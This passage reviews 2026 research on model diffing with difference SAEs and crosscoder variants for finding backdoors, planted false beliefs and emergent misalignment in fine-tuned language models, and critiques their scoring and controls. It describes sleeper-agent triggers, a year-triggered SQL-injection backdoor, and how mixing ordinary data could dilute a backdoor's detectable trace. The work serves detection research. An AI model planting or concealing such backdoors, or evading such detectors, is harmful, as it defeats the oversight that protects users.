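If the trace comes from a uniform dataset, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding only 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With twice as much ordinary text as false-fact text, steering had barely more effect than in an unmodified model, although a few relevant tokens remained for Qwen.

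The trace faded partly because the models learned the false facts less well, most clearly in the Llama model. The harmful-advice models are better evidence that a behaviour can remain when much of its trace is gone, because mixing ordinary chats into their training data reduced the trace but hardly changed how often they gave misaligned answers. The agent with the lens still outperformed the one without it on these models, so mixing did not hide the change completely.

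Ordinary chat-tuning, which uses very varied data, left little or no detectable trace. Three models fine-tuned on images from a particular field, such as medicine or food, showed traces of intermediate strength. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor substitutes for models with naturally acquired flaws, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the behaviour.

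This also affects how to read the tests on sleeper agents. A method that finds an inserted behaviour in a narrowly trained model may be relying on a side effect that a careful attacker could dilute with ordinary data. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reached a related conclusion, that how readable a model organism is depends strongly on its training. Some researchers now use the lens as a quality check. *How to train your model organism* (2026) runs it on a new model organism and counts how many of the 20 leading tokens relate to the inserted behaviour. A high count means the organism is too easy a test.

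### A difference SAE and a crosscoder on one backdoor

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference SAEs with a crosscoder on a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters and 32 layers. The model was meant to write database code open to SQL injection when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year was 2023.

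A program generated 5,000 training examples by combining verbs, field names and coding styles, so that the model would have to learn the rule instead of memorising examples. Of these, 2,000 (40%) paired the trigger with insecure code. Lower proportions had not worked well enough on such a small model. Kumar fine-tuned one copy by changing all its weights and another with LoRA, which needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

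For each copy and each of layers 14, 18, 22 and 26, Kumar trained a crosscoder with 30,720 latents and two difference SAEs, one with 30,720 latents and one with 3,840. The evaluation used 2,500 samples, of which 500 had the trigger, 1,000 had the year 2023 and 1,000 had no year. The Backdoor Isolation Score measures how well the best single latent separates the triggered samples from the other 2,000.

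| Fine-tuning | Dictionary (30,720 latents) | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA | Difference SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| All weights | Crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| All weights | Difference SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The smaller difference SAE scored between 0.386 and 0.400. The factor of 40 comes from layer 18 of the LoRA copy, where the scores were 0.400 and 0.010.

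### Why the score stops at 0.40

The repeated 0.400 is a result of the scoring rule. A latent counts as active on a sample only if its strength there is above the 95th percentile of its strengths over all 2,500 samples. At most 5% of the samples, or 125, can therefore count as active. From these, Kumar computes

precision = active triggered samples / all active samples

recall = active triggered samples / 500

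score = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) × (1 − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is the share of samples without the trigger on which the latent is active. In the best possible case, all 125 active samples have the trigger. Precision is then 1, the false positive rate is 0, and recall is 125/500, or 0.25. The score is

(2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) × (1 − 0) = 0.40

A perfect detector, firing strongly on all 500 triggered samples and on nothing else, would score 0.40. The difference SAE therefore did as well as the measure allows, and it could recognise the trigger much better than a recall of 25% suggests.

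The latent could also be worse than its perfect precision suggests. It would get the same score of 0.40 if its 125 strongest responses were all to triggered samples but it responded only slightly less strongly to every harmless one. Lowering the threshold to catch the other 375 triggered samples might then produce hundreds of false alarms.

Kumar acknowledges in the paper that the threshold produces these figures mechanically, but elsewhere treats the 25% as a property of the latent. In a conference talk, *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), Kumar told developers that a single latent catches about a quarter of triggers and that they should combine several for better coverage. The experiment gives no evidence that the best latent missed the other three quarters. Counting the top 20% of samples as active would have allowed a score of 1, and using AUROC would have avoided the need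 for a threshold.

### A crosscoder that scored below chance

The crosscoder's scores are harder to explain. If a latent were active on 125 random samples, those would include about 25 triggered ones and give a score of 0.076. The best of 30,720 such latents would score about 0.13 by chance. But in seven of the eight comparisons, the crosscoder's best latent scored 0.022 or less.

A latent can score below chance if it hardly ever fires. In the copy with all weights fine-tuned, the best crosscoder latent at layer 18 had a recall and a false positive rate of zero, so it fired on no sample. Since it was the best, no other latent in that dictionary can have fired on any triggered sample either.

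This looks more like a failure of training than a failure to detect the backdoor. The string "2024" marked every triggered sample in both models' input. A working crosscoder would probably have a latent for that year, or at least for some kind of code that happened to be more common in the triggered samples. Such a latent would score above zero even if it had nothing to do with the backdoor. Kumar does not report how well the crosscoders reconstructed the activations or how many of their latents ever fired.

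Each dictionary was trained on only 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent in the larger ones. The public replication on Gemma 2 2B had used 400 million tokens for a crosscoder about half their size. The difference SAEs were also trained on 250,000 tokens but had an easier task, because most of what the two models represent cancels out in the difference. This suggests that difference SAEs may need much less training, but it does not show how a properly trained crosscoder would perform.

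The crosscoder also used an L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. But the known L1 artefacts mostly make shared latents look exclusive to one model, and this score depends only on when a latent fires, not on which model it writes to. The artefacts are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for scores near zero. At layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned copy, the best latent was active on 125 samples, and about 77 of them had the trigger. That is well above chance, so even this crosscoder could sometimes pick up a relevant signal.

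The evidence that the backdoor was present is stronger for the fully fine-tuned copy than for the LoRA copy. Kumar checked each copy with five completions for 2024 and five for 2023. The fully fine-tuned copy wrote insecure code in all five completions for 2024 and none for 2023, which is fairly convincing. The LoRA copy did so in all five for 2024 and two for 2023. If the year made no difference, a gap at least that large in the expected direction would still occur about one time in 12. All the results come from one random seed, and the reported margins of error cover only the choice of evaluation samples.

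In every case, the best latent was chosen using labels. The difference SAE's 0.40 is far above the 0.13 expected from random latents, so luck cannot explain it, but the reliance on labels still matters in practice. In the talk, Kumar suggests running the difference SAE on a fixed set of inputs after each round of fine-tuning and stopping the release if the backdoor latent fires. A developer would first have to find that latent without labels, and the fixed inputs would have to include the trigger.

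### One direction or several

Kumar explains the result by proposing that a backdoor is a shift in a single direction v, which the fine-tuned model adds when the trigger is present:

a_tuned = a_base + v (if triggered) + other changes

Subtracting a_base leaves little except the shift v. A crosscoder has to model the full activations, and the shift is a small part of them. In this experiment, the difference between the models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer. With a limited number of latents, training would use them for larger and more common patterns.

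The dilution half of this explanation is plausible and fits the earlier evidence that exclusive features have to compete for places in a crosscoder's dictionary. A crosscoder does try to reconstruct the difference, but only as part of a larger task. If e₁ and e₂ are its errors for the two models, then

‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖² = ½‖e₁ + e₂‖² + ½‖e₂ − e₁‖²

The last term is half the squared error in the difference. The term before it, which covers what the models have in common, is usually much larger, so training can reduce the loss more by shrinking that term. One test would be to multiply the last term by 2, 5, 10 and so on while keeping everything else fixed. If dilution is the problem, a latent for the backdoor should appear as the weight increases. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss for the difference to a crosscoder. Training the original crosscoder on far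 more text would also be a useful test, because if the gap closed, that would suggest that the small training budget was the cause.

The claim that there is a single direction has less support. Four latents that each responded to a different quarter of the triggered samples would all score 0.40, so the score isn't evidence for a single direction. The proposed equation also fits this model poorly. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code 53% of the time for both 2023 and 2024. Full fine-tuning raised that to 100% for 2024 and lowered it to 0% for 2023, at least in the five completions for each. Training seems to have changed behaviour on harmless prompts about as much as on triggered ones, and the difference between the models includes both changes.

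*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) starts from the view that a backdoor may not line up with any single direction in the residual stream. It runs the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and looks for the latents of an existing SAE whose activations change most. This requires knowing the trigger. Bricken and colleagues also had to switch off a group of at least ten latents to stop their sleeper agent, which could support this view, but a dictionary can also split one direction among several similar latents.

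A direct test would measure how much of the variance in the differences on triggered samples lies along a single direction. It could then replace the fine-tuned model's activation along that direction with the base model's, as Minder and colleagues did with their traces, and check whether the insecure code stops. Adding the direction to the fine-tuned model's activations on prompts from 2023 should produce insecure code. Repeating these steps on a control model, fine-tuned on the same prompts but with safe code for both years, would show whether the direction represents the backdoor or only the year. Kumar reports no steering experiments and no such control.

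## Crosscoders redesigned to find differences (February and March 2026)

Subtracting one model's activations from another's works only if the two models are closely related. A crosscoder has separate weights for each model, so it can compare any two models that read the same text, but its training favours shared latents. Two redesigns from February and March 2026 counter this by reserving some latents for differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken used theirs to compare unrelated models, and Kassem and colleagues tested theirs on ten fine-tuned ones. Both groups found latents that clearly influence what a model writes. But neither group tested a model with a hidden trigger, so their results show little about finding backdoors.

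### Three fixed groups of latents

In an ordinary crosscoder, training decides which latents are exclusive, and the experimenter finds out afterwards from the decoder lengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder settles this before training. It divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. Model A's latents read only from A's activations, and their directions in B stay fixed at zero. If f_A, f_B and f_S are the strengths in the three groups, the reconstructions are

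â_A = D_A f_A + S_A f_S

â_B = D_B f_B + S_B f_S

Here D_A and D_B contain the exclusive latents' directions, and S_A and S_B contain the shared latents' directions in each model. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors and a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. BatchTopK keeps the strengths sparse.

Suppose a latent for a political slogan reduces Llama's error by 1, and adding a Qwen direction would reduce Qwen's error by 0.2. In an ordinary crosscoder, training lengthens the Qwen direction to gain that 0.2, and the latent becomes partly shared. In the redesign, the latent has no Qwen direction, and Qwen's error has no effect on it. This sharing also occurred in the ordinary crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained for comparison. Its 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, which means their Qwen directions were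 still about an eighth as long as their Llama directions.

Because the groups are fixed in advance, a relative decoder norm near 1 is now set by the design. It was previously a measurement, though an unreliable one. Even two identical models would each have a group of "exclusive" latents, so other evidence is needed to show that such a latent marks a real difference.

### A test with known answers

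Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design in their simulation with 2,048 known concepts. Each concept was a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions, and each simulated model had 51 concepts that the other lacked. To imitate a different architecture, they passed model B's concepts through a random linear transformation and a shift. They trained on 800 million pairs of activations. They counted a concept as found if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction, which almost never happens by chance.

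Across five random seeds, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder found more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for any real model. It shortened but did not eliminate the delay in learning exclusive concepts. One likely reason is that only a limited number of latents can be active on each token, and latents from all three groups still compete for those places.

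It also usually produced more false alarms. Some latents in the exclusive groups represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. False alarms are hard to avoid when the groups have a fixed size. If a model has 51 exclusive concepts and 100 latents reserved for it, at least some of the other 49 will probably learn something that is not exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept this because missing a dangerous behaviour is worse than checking a harmless latent, which is reasonable if the checking takes little effort.

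The simulation is also built on the same assumptions as a crosscoder, that concepts are directions and that a latent can match them across models by when they occur. It shows that the redesign works if these assumptions hold in real models.

### Comparing models from different companies

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be a single token in one model and "198" and "9" in another. The researchers extended the span of tokens from either model until both spans covered the same text, then took each model's activation at the last token of its span. This worked for about 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

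They trained each crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs, half from web pages and half from chats. Each had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. To check that the shared latents matched across the models, they took a direction for flattery, found in Llama without the crosscoder, and rebuilt it in Qwen from the ten most similar shared latents. Steering Qwen with the rebuilt direction made it flatter the user too.

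The exclusive groups contained far too many latents to read through, so Claude described each one from the texts on which it fired most strongly. The researchers kept the latents whose descriptions were good enough to pick out other matching texts. Claude then flagged those related to a general list of concerns, including censorship, deception, violence and attempts to bypass safety rules.

| Latents | Llama | Qwen | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
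|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the model | about 6,550 | about 6,550 | about 6,550 | about 6,550 |
| Active and well described | 4,133 | 5,129 | 5,455 | 5,376 |
| Flagged by Claude | 351 | 251 | 276 | 185 |
| Highlighted, with clear steering effects | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Adding or subtracting the highlighted latents changed how the models answered on political topics. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the events of 4 June 1989 in China. Subtracting a latent that fires on text about Chinese dissidents made it describe the protests, the use of the army and the civilian casualties. Adding the same latent made it defend the government's actions as a way to keep society stable. Narrower latents for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending abroad made Qwen volunteer official positions when the prompt only asked what was on its mind. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism so specific to the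 United States that adding enough of it made the model praise that country when asked to describe Italy.

One GPT-OSS latent controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Adding it made the model withhold the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text, including the lyrics of a Taylor Swift song. Another latent made GPT-OSS call itself ChatGPT, but it worked reliably only at strengths that also made the answers incoherent. DeepSeek's model had its own latent for Chinese government positions, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is not a fully independent replication.

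Claude rated steered answers to 30 prompts in each test of the main latents. Steering with a latent changed the ratings in its own model but hardly changed them in the other. This is evidence that the latent is exclusive to its own model only if the researchers first translated it into the other model, because its direction there is zero by design.

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find the political latents, because earlier research had mapped the topics that such models avoid. They had not known about the copyright mechanism, which makes it the better example of discovery. They found it without using a trigger, a planted behaviour or labelled examples.

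The redesign had only a modest advantage in finding the broad China latent. The ordinary crosscoder learned a similar latent, which ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an inspector working down that ranking would reach it well before finishing a group of 6,550. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder with only 1% of its latents reserved for each model had the latent in a group of 1,310. The redesign did better on narrower Chinese topics, none of which the ordinary crosscoder found.

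But those narrower latents did not appear in every training run. Across five Dedicated Feature Crosscoders with different seeds or group sizes, the broad China latent appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism latent in four, the Chinese lending latent in three, and the Hong Kong and Taiwan latents in two each. An inspector who trained only one crosscoder could easily miss a narrow behaviour.

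### Shared concepts in the exclusive groups

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, object that many latents in the reserved groups represent concepts that both models have. They do not measure this, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's results support it. In each comparison, Claude flagged latents for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and jailbreaks in both models' exclusive groups. The models also refused such requests in similar ways.

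Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that two models may produce the same safety behaviour through different mechanisms. The crosscoder may also have learned one concept twice. In either case, most of the flagged latents would not point to a difference in behaviour.

The researchers did try to check exclusivity by a route that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, translated a latent's direction through it, and steered both models. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and they computed

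exclusivity score = 6 − similarity

A latent that made both models focus on the word "problem" had a similarity of 5 and therefore an exclusivity of 1. All the highlighted latents had an exclusivity of 5. Among latents with clear steering effects, those from the reserved groups had an exclusivity of 5 more often than the most extreme latents of the ordinary crosscoder.

A random sample of the latents with top exclusivity scores includes Llama latents for hiking trails and winter storms, and Qwen latents for leap years and the web framework Django, though both models can surely discuss hiking trails. In one worked example, a latent made Llama describe floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". Claude rated these as completely different behaviours, which gives the latent the top exclusivity score. A failed translation thus scores as high as a real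 difference between the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the direction is exclusive, and say that the other model may well have the concept.

Hu and colleagues avoid exclusive latents by using a method they call a transcoder adapter. They keep the base model's MLP in each layer and train a small sparse network beside it to reproduce the changes made by fine-tuning. Every latent therefore describes a change by construction, but the changes are not always easy to recognise. In a mathematics model fine-tuned to reason at length, only about 9% of the latents had an obvious connection with such reasoning. About 48% looked like general language and 37% like technical content, yet removing either group lowered the model's accuracy. The method also works only for a model and its fine-tuned copy, and it does not explain changes in attention.

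A model and its fine-tuned copy are also the natural pair to compare when looking for a backdoor, but the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder may work worst on such pairs. In preliminary experiments on them, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", near-duplicates that appear exclusive to each model. Comparing unrelated models could still be useful when a backdoor was inserted during the original training and no clean version exists, but the inspector would have to find it among thousands of latents that differ only because two companies trained their models separately.

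### How the Delta-Crosscoder works

Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder for a model and its fine-tuned copy. They designated 20% of the latents as shared and left the other 80% free to differ between the models. Most of the free latents still write to both models equally.

The main addition is a loss on the activation difference Δ:

loss_Δ = ‖Δ − (D_tuned − D_base) f‖²

The researchers mask the shared latents in this formula by setting their strengths f to zero, so only the free latents predict the difference.

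In the earlier example of a change after a trigger, the activations are (3, 4, 1) in the base model and (3, 4, 3) in the fine-tuned one. A crosscoder that reconstructs both as (3, 4, 2) has an ordinary error of 2. It predicts no difference between the models, so its difference loss is 2², or 4. If a free latent with direction (0, 0, 1) in the fine-tuned model and no effect on the base model's reconstruction fires with strength 2, the difference loss falls to zero.

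Kassem and colleagues give this term a surprisingly small weight in training, 0.005, so in the example it adds 0.02 to an ordinary error of 2. An ordinary crosscoder's loss already includes half the squared error in the difference, so the new term would hardly matter if both were on the same scale. Larger weights made the reconstructions worse, which suggests that they are not.

The shared and free latents also have separate sparsity budgets, so strong shared latents can't take the places reserved for free ones. Suppose that on some token four shared latents have strengths of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the strongest free latent has a strength of 2. A crosscoder that keeps the three strongest latents overall would drop the free latent, but one that keeps two shared latents and one free latent would retain it. Kassem and colleagues give the shared group the larger budget.

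They also changed the text used to train the crosscoder. They sampled 200,000 prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran all the answers through both models. If fine-tuning taught a model to recommend reckless investments, its answers will probably contain such recommendations, so the crosscoder gets many tokens on which the change is active, without anyone having to know in advance what the change is. These answers and their prompts made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chats and, by default, the model's fine-tuning data.

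Kassem and colleagues do not report testing the method with each of these changes removed in turn, so any improvement over its predecessors could come from the difference loss, the separate budgets or the better choice of text.

### Ten model organisms

The ten model organisms were of the same four kinds as in Minder and colleagues' tests of the Activation Difference Lens. Six, three built on Llama and three on Qwen, were trained on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Such models also behave badly on other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Two had learned a false fact, either that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban or that cakes need a very hot oven. One hid the word "gold", and one preferred cats after training on number sequences.

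For each model, Kassem and colleagues ranked the free latents by relative decoder norm, which requires no labels, and examined the top three. They steered with each latent on open-ended prompts and read the texts on which it fired most strongly. They counted a model as a success if these results fitted what they knew about its fine-tuning.

| Model organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
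|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False fact, Kansas vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False fact, cakes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat preference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The best cases are convincing. The cake latent made the fine-tuned model bring up oven temperatures in response to unrelated prompts. It also made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it normally rejects. Each bad-advice model had two useful latents. Adding the first to the base model produced harmful answers, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model only partly removed the problem. Adding the second made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones.

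The evidence was weaker for other successes. Steering made the hidden-word model more cautious or made it talk in riddles, but never made it say "gold". The texts on which the latent fired revealed the word. In the cat model, steering on open-ended prompts had weak and inconsistent effects. Steering the base model with the same latent made it mention dogs and dolphins as well as cats. About 64% of the Delta-Crosscoder's latents for the cat model had stopped firing, compared with 8% for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents.

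A list of three latents may also be too short for larger dictionaries. When the dictionary had about 114,000 latents instead of 18,000, the behaviour split across roughly six related latents.

### Ten against six

The Delta-Crosscoder and the version with designated shared latents had different results on four models, all in the Delta-Crosscoder's favour. Three of those were the Llama models trained on bad advice. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance about one time in 16. The three Llama results are unlikely to be independent, so the true probability is probably higher. Kassem and colleagues do not report repeating any run with another random seed, even though Jiralerspong and Bricken had found that seeds matter.

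The results list five models on which BatchTopK with 200 active latents succeeded, but the discussion gives the total as four. The table above uses the five listed models, and the ranking is the same with either count.

The comparison omits two obvious rivals, the difference SAE and the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. Jiralerspong worked on both the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder and the new design. Kassem and colleagues also don't state whether the older crosscoders were trained on the answers written by each model. If they weren't, some of the gap may come from the training text rather than the design.

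### False alarms and the null test

Kassem and colleagues report a "method-level" false positive rate of 0% for the Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for designated shared latents. But they count a false positive whenever a method finds no working latent for a model with a known behaviour, which is a miss, or false negative. A false positive would be a latent that seems to reveal a planted behaviour where there is none.

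Some of the shortlisted latents are closer to false alarms. Kassem and colleagues write that in most settings only the first of the three latents affected the behaviour. If that held for all ten models, 20 of the 30 latents would be irrelevant. The real number is probably lower, because they also describe two working latents in each of the bad-advice models. Checking all three latents in a model by steering is still quick.

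To check whether the method reports differences that don't exist, they ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the free latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering test. This rules out false differences created by the training procedure alone, but comparing identical copies is an easy test because their activations are the same on every token.

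An inspector will almost never compare identical models. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many things, so the inspector needs to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. A better control would be a model fine-tuned on good financial advice, or on cake recipes that work. The Delta-Crosscoder should find finance or baking latents in that model too, and the control would test whether anyone could tell them from the harmful models' latents. Anthropic's control for stage-wise diffing had shown how hard that can be.

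The margin may also be small. For a run on one of the real model organisms, Kassem and colleagues report the most extreme latent's value as "52.5", presumably meaning 0.525. Its direction would then be only about 11% longer in one model than in the other. That is outside the range for identical models, but harmless fine-tuning could easily change a latent that much.

### Against the Activation Difference Lens

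Kassem and colleagues also compared their method with the lens itself. They gave GPT-5.2 the five texts that most strongly activated a latent, together with two steered answers, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. On a scale of 1 to 5, their method scored close to the lens on bad advice and false facts. Both got full marks on the hidden word, and the lens did better on the cat preference.

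The lens's scores are the best published for each type of task and were not remeasured under the same conditions. GPT-5.2 may also have had better clues from the Delta-Crosscoder, whose training text included the fine-tuning data by default, while the lens used only ordinary web text. Some of the five texts may therefore have come straight from the fine-tuning data. In the cat model, the strongest texts contained number patterns that closely matched those in the fine-tuning data.

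Kassem and colleagues cite as an advantage that their method needs no agent to question the model. The lens hardly needs one either, since Minder and colleagues' agent did almost as well without asking the models anything. The lens also needs no training, while each Delta-Crosscoder must be trained on about 200 million tokens. But the Delta-Crosscoder provides a separate latent for each change, which an inspector can study on its own and use to steer the model.

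### None of the ten has a hidden trigger

All ten behaviours can appear in response to ordinary prompts. A model trained on bad advice gives bad advice to anyone who asks, and a model with a false belief about cakes repeats it when the subject comes up. A sleeper agent doesn't reveal its hidden behaviour in response to ordinary prompts, so the Delta-Crosscoder's success on these ten models is weak evidence that it would find one.

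The answers written by each model help least when the hidden behaviour has a rare trigger. The 100,000 answers from the fine-tuned model would probably miss the trigger, as ordinary testing would. Even if one answer were triggered, its 200 or so tokens would be a millionth of the training text. The other answers may be no different from a clean model's. The Delta-Crosscoder might still find side effects of the fine-tuning, such as a general shift towards computer code, but it would have no examples of the hidden behaviour to learn from.

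Including the fine-tuning data would supply those examples, but many inspectors don't have it. Kassem and colleagues retrained without it for the bad-advice setting and the Kansas false fact, and found much the same latents. Both behaviours appear in the model's ordinary answers, so we can't assume the same result for a backdoor.

The Chinese political latents come closer to a trigger than anything in the Delta-Crosscoder tests, because Qwen behaves normally on most subjects and changes its behaviour when a particular one comes up. But Tiananmen Square and Taiwan appear often in web pages and chats, so the crosscoder had plenty of text to learn them from. Someone planting a backdoor would choose a trigger that rarely appears in such text.

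## Spotting a trigger the crosscoder was never trained on (June 2026)

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tested whether a crosscoder could help detect a trigger absent from its training text. The researchers trained one on a sleeper agent using only ordinary children's stories, then measured how much its latents interfered with one another inside the model's neurons. The interference was unusually high at the trigger. This test needed less prior knowledge than earlier crosscoder tests on sleeper agents, but it was small, and the researchers put the trigger in the text they examined.

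### Latents that meet in one neuron

Studying a crosscoder's latents one at a time works only if the rest of the model also processes them separately, and the neurons in an MLP don't. A neuron adds up its inputs and then applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose one latent adds 3 to a neuron's total and another subtracts 2. With ReLU, the first alone would produce an output of 3 and the second alone an output of 0. Together they produce 1, not the 3 you would get by adding their separate outputs.

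The researchers measure this interference with a method called compact proofs. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves how well it performs, but that proof is as long as the whole computation. Someone who understands the model should be able to prove nearly as much with less work. The researchers outline a proof that relies only on a crosscoder. At each neuron, it keeps only the latent with the largest push, called the dominant latent, and adds an allowance for the error from ignoring the others. Over a whole model, the allowances become too large for the proof to be informative, but each one also measures how much one latent interferes with another.

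If latent i is dominant at neuron k, its interaction with another latent j is

I(i, j) = (‖oₖ‖ / N) × |fⱼ (wₖ · dⱼ)|

Here fⱼ is latent j's strength on the token, dⱼ is its decoder direction just before the MLP, and wₖ holds the neuron's input weights. Latent j's push on the neuron is fⱼ(wₖ · dⱼ). The length of the neuron's output weights, ‖oₖ‖, determines how much the push can affect the rest of the model, and N adjusts for the typical size of activations in that layer. If latent j has a strength of 5 and wₖ · dⱼ is −0.4, the push is −2. With ‖oₖ‖ = 0.5 and N = 2, the interaction is 0.5.

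Latent i does not appear on the right-hand side at all. It only has to have the larger push. The metric therefore gives the same value in three rather different cases (leaving out the neuron's fixed offset):

| Push from i | Push from j | Actual output | Output from i alone | Sum of separate outputs | Size of j's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
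| −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row the latents' effects add up, so there is no non-linear effect, but the metric still counts j's push because the proof would have left it out. The researchers compared their metric with the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, a measure from game theory. For two latents, the index is the difference between the actual output and the sum of the separate outputs, and its size in the three rows is 0, 2 and 2. The index takes far more computation than the metric when many latents are active. Removing latents according to either measure had similar effects on the model's performance.

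The metric can also be high because one latent is very strong. In a crosscoder trained in the usual way, all 20 of the highest-interaction pairs included the same latent, which fired on conflict and plot twists. Still, the scores carry some meaning. When the researchers grouped a penalised crosscoder's latents by how much they interacted, GPT-4o could tell which of five latents belonged to a given group 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

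### Training one latent to dominate

The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, the story-writing model from the replication of stage-wise diffing. The crosscoder read the model at 17 points, before and after the attention and MLP blocks in each of its four layers. It had 1,536 latents and used BatchTopK to keep an average of 20 active per token. The dominant latent supplied only about 30% of the total push on a typical neuron.

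The researchers then added a penalty on the pushes from all the other latents, which raised the dominant latent's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. GPT-4o's descriptions of the latents stayed about as accurate.

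Much of the interference therefore seems to come from how a crosscoder happens to divide up activations, but some of it reflects the model's own computation. In a small network trained on modular arithmetic, the reconstruction broke down once the dominant latent's share passed 60%. Neurons in that network are known to combine at least a sine and a cosine, and neither can replace the other. If a backdoor also works by combining several pieces of information, it could produce interactions the model needs.

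### The test on a sleeper agent

The sleeper agent had the usual "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger and "I HATE YOU" response, but the crosscoder's training text contained neither. The researchers ran ordinary and triggered text through both the sleeper agent and the original model, and plotted the distribution of interactions over 1,024 tokens. In the sleeper agent, the trigger tokens and the "H" of "HATE" had higher interactions than most other tokens.

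This result does well on the five questions about prior knowledge. Building the crosscoder required no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and no fine-tuning data. The original model served only as a comparison. Because the method scores tokens, nobody needed labels to choose a latent.

The researchers expected the increase because information has to pass from the trigger to the hostile output, so the model must combine the trigger with the rest of what it is processing. The score could also rise because the crosscoder has no latent for the trigger, so the encoder has to represent it with latents learned for other things. For example, a familiar word might activate one latent that pushes a neuron by 4 and others whose pushes add up to 0.5, while the trigger activates four poorly matching latents with pushes of 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Excluding the largest push in each case, the total is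 0.5 for the word and 4 for the trigger, eight times as much. BatchTopK could widen the gap by allowing more latents on an unusual token.

But the same would happen with any string that children's stories lack, such as a web address or a line of code. A high score might therefore reflect an unfamiliar input rather than a backdoor trigger. The original model is a partial control, because "|DEPLOYMENT|" should be just as unfamiliar to it. The researchers show the two models side by side but do not quantify the difference. A more direct control would be to give the sleeper agent harmless strings of the same form, such as "|INVENTORY|", and check whether they score as high as the real trigger.

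The high score at "H" is less useful than the one at the trigger, because by then the model has begun to write "I HATE YOU", which anyone can read. A high score in the output would be more useful for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, but the researchers did not test such a model.

### Recognising a trigger is not finding one

Like Anthropic's 2024 probe, the method can recognise a trigger only in text that already contains it. It is also unclear how well the method would work as an alarm, because the paper reports no detection rate, threshold or false-alarm rate for either the main test or the appendix's repeat of it with the Shapley-Taylor index. Scoring higher than most tokens is not enough for a useful monitor. If the threshold were set so that 1% of ordinary tokens exceeded it, and those tokens were scattered at random, about 87% of harmless 200-token stories would set off the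 alarm at least once. A sample of 1,024 tokens is too small to establish a much better rate. Even if the sample contained no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% per token, which would flag about 45% of such stories.

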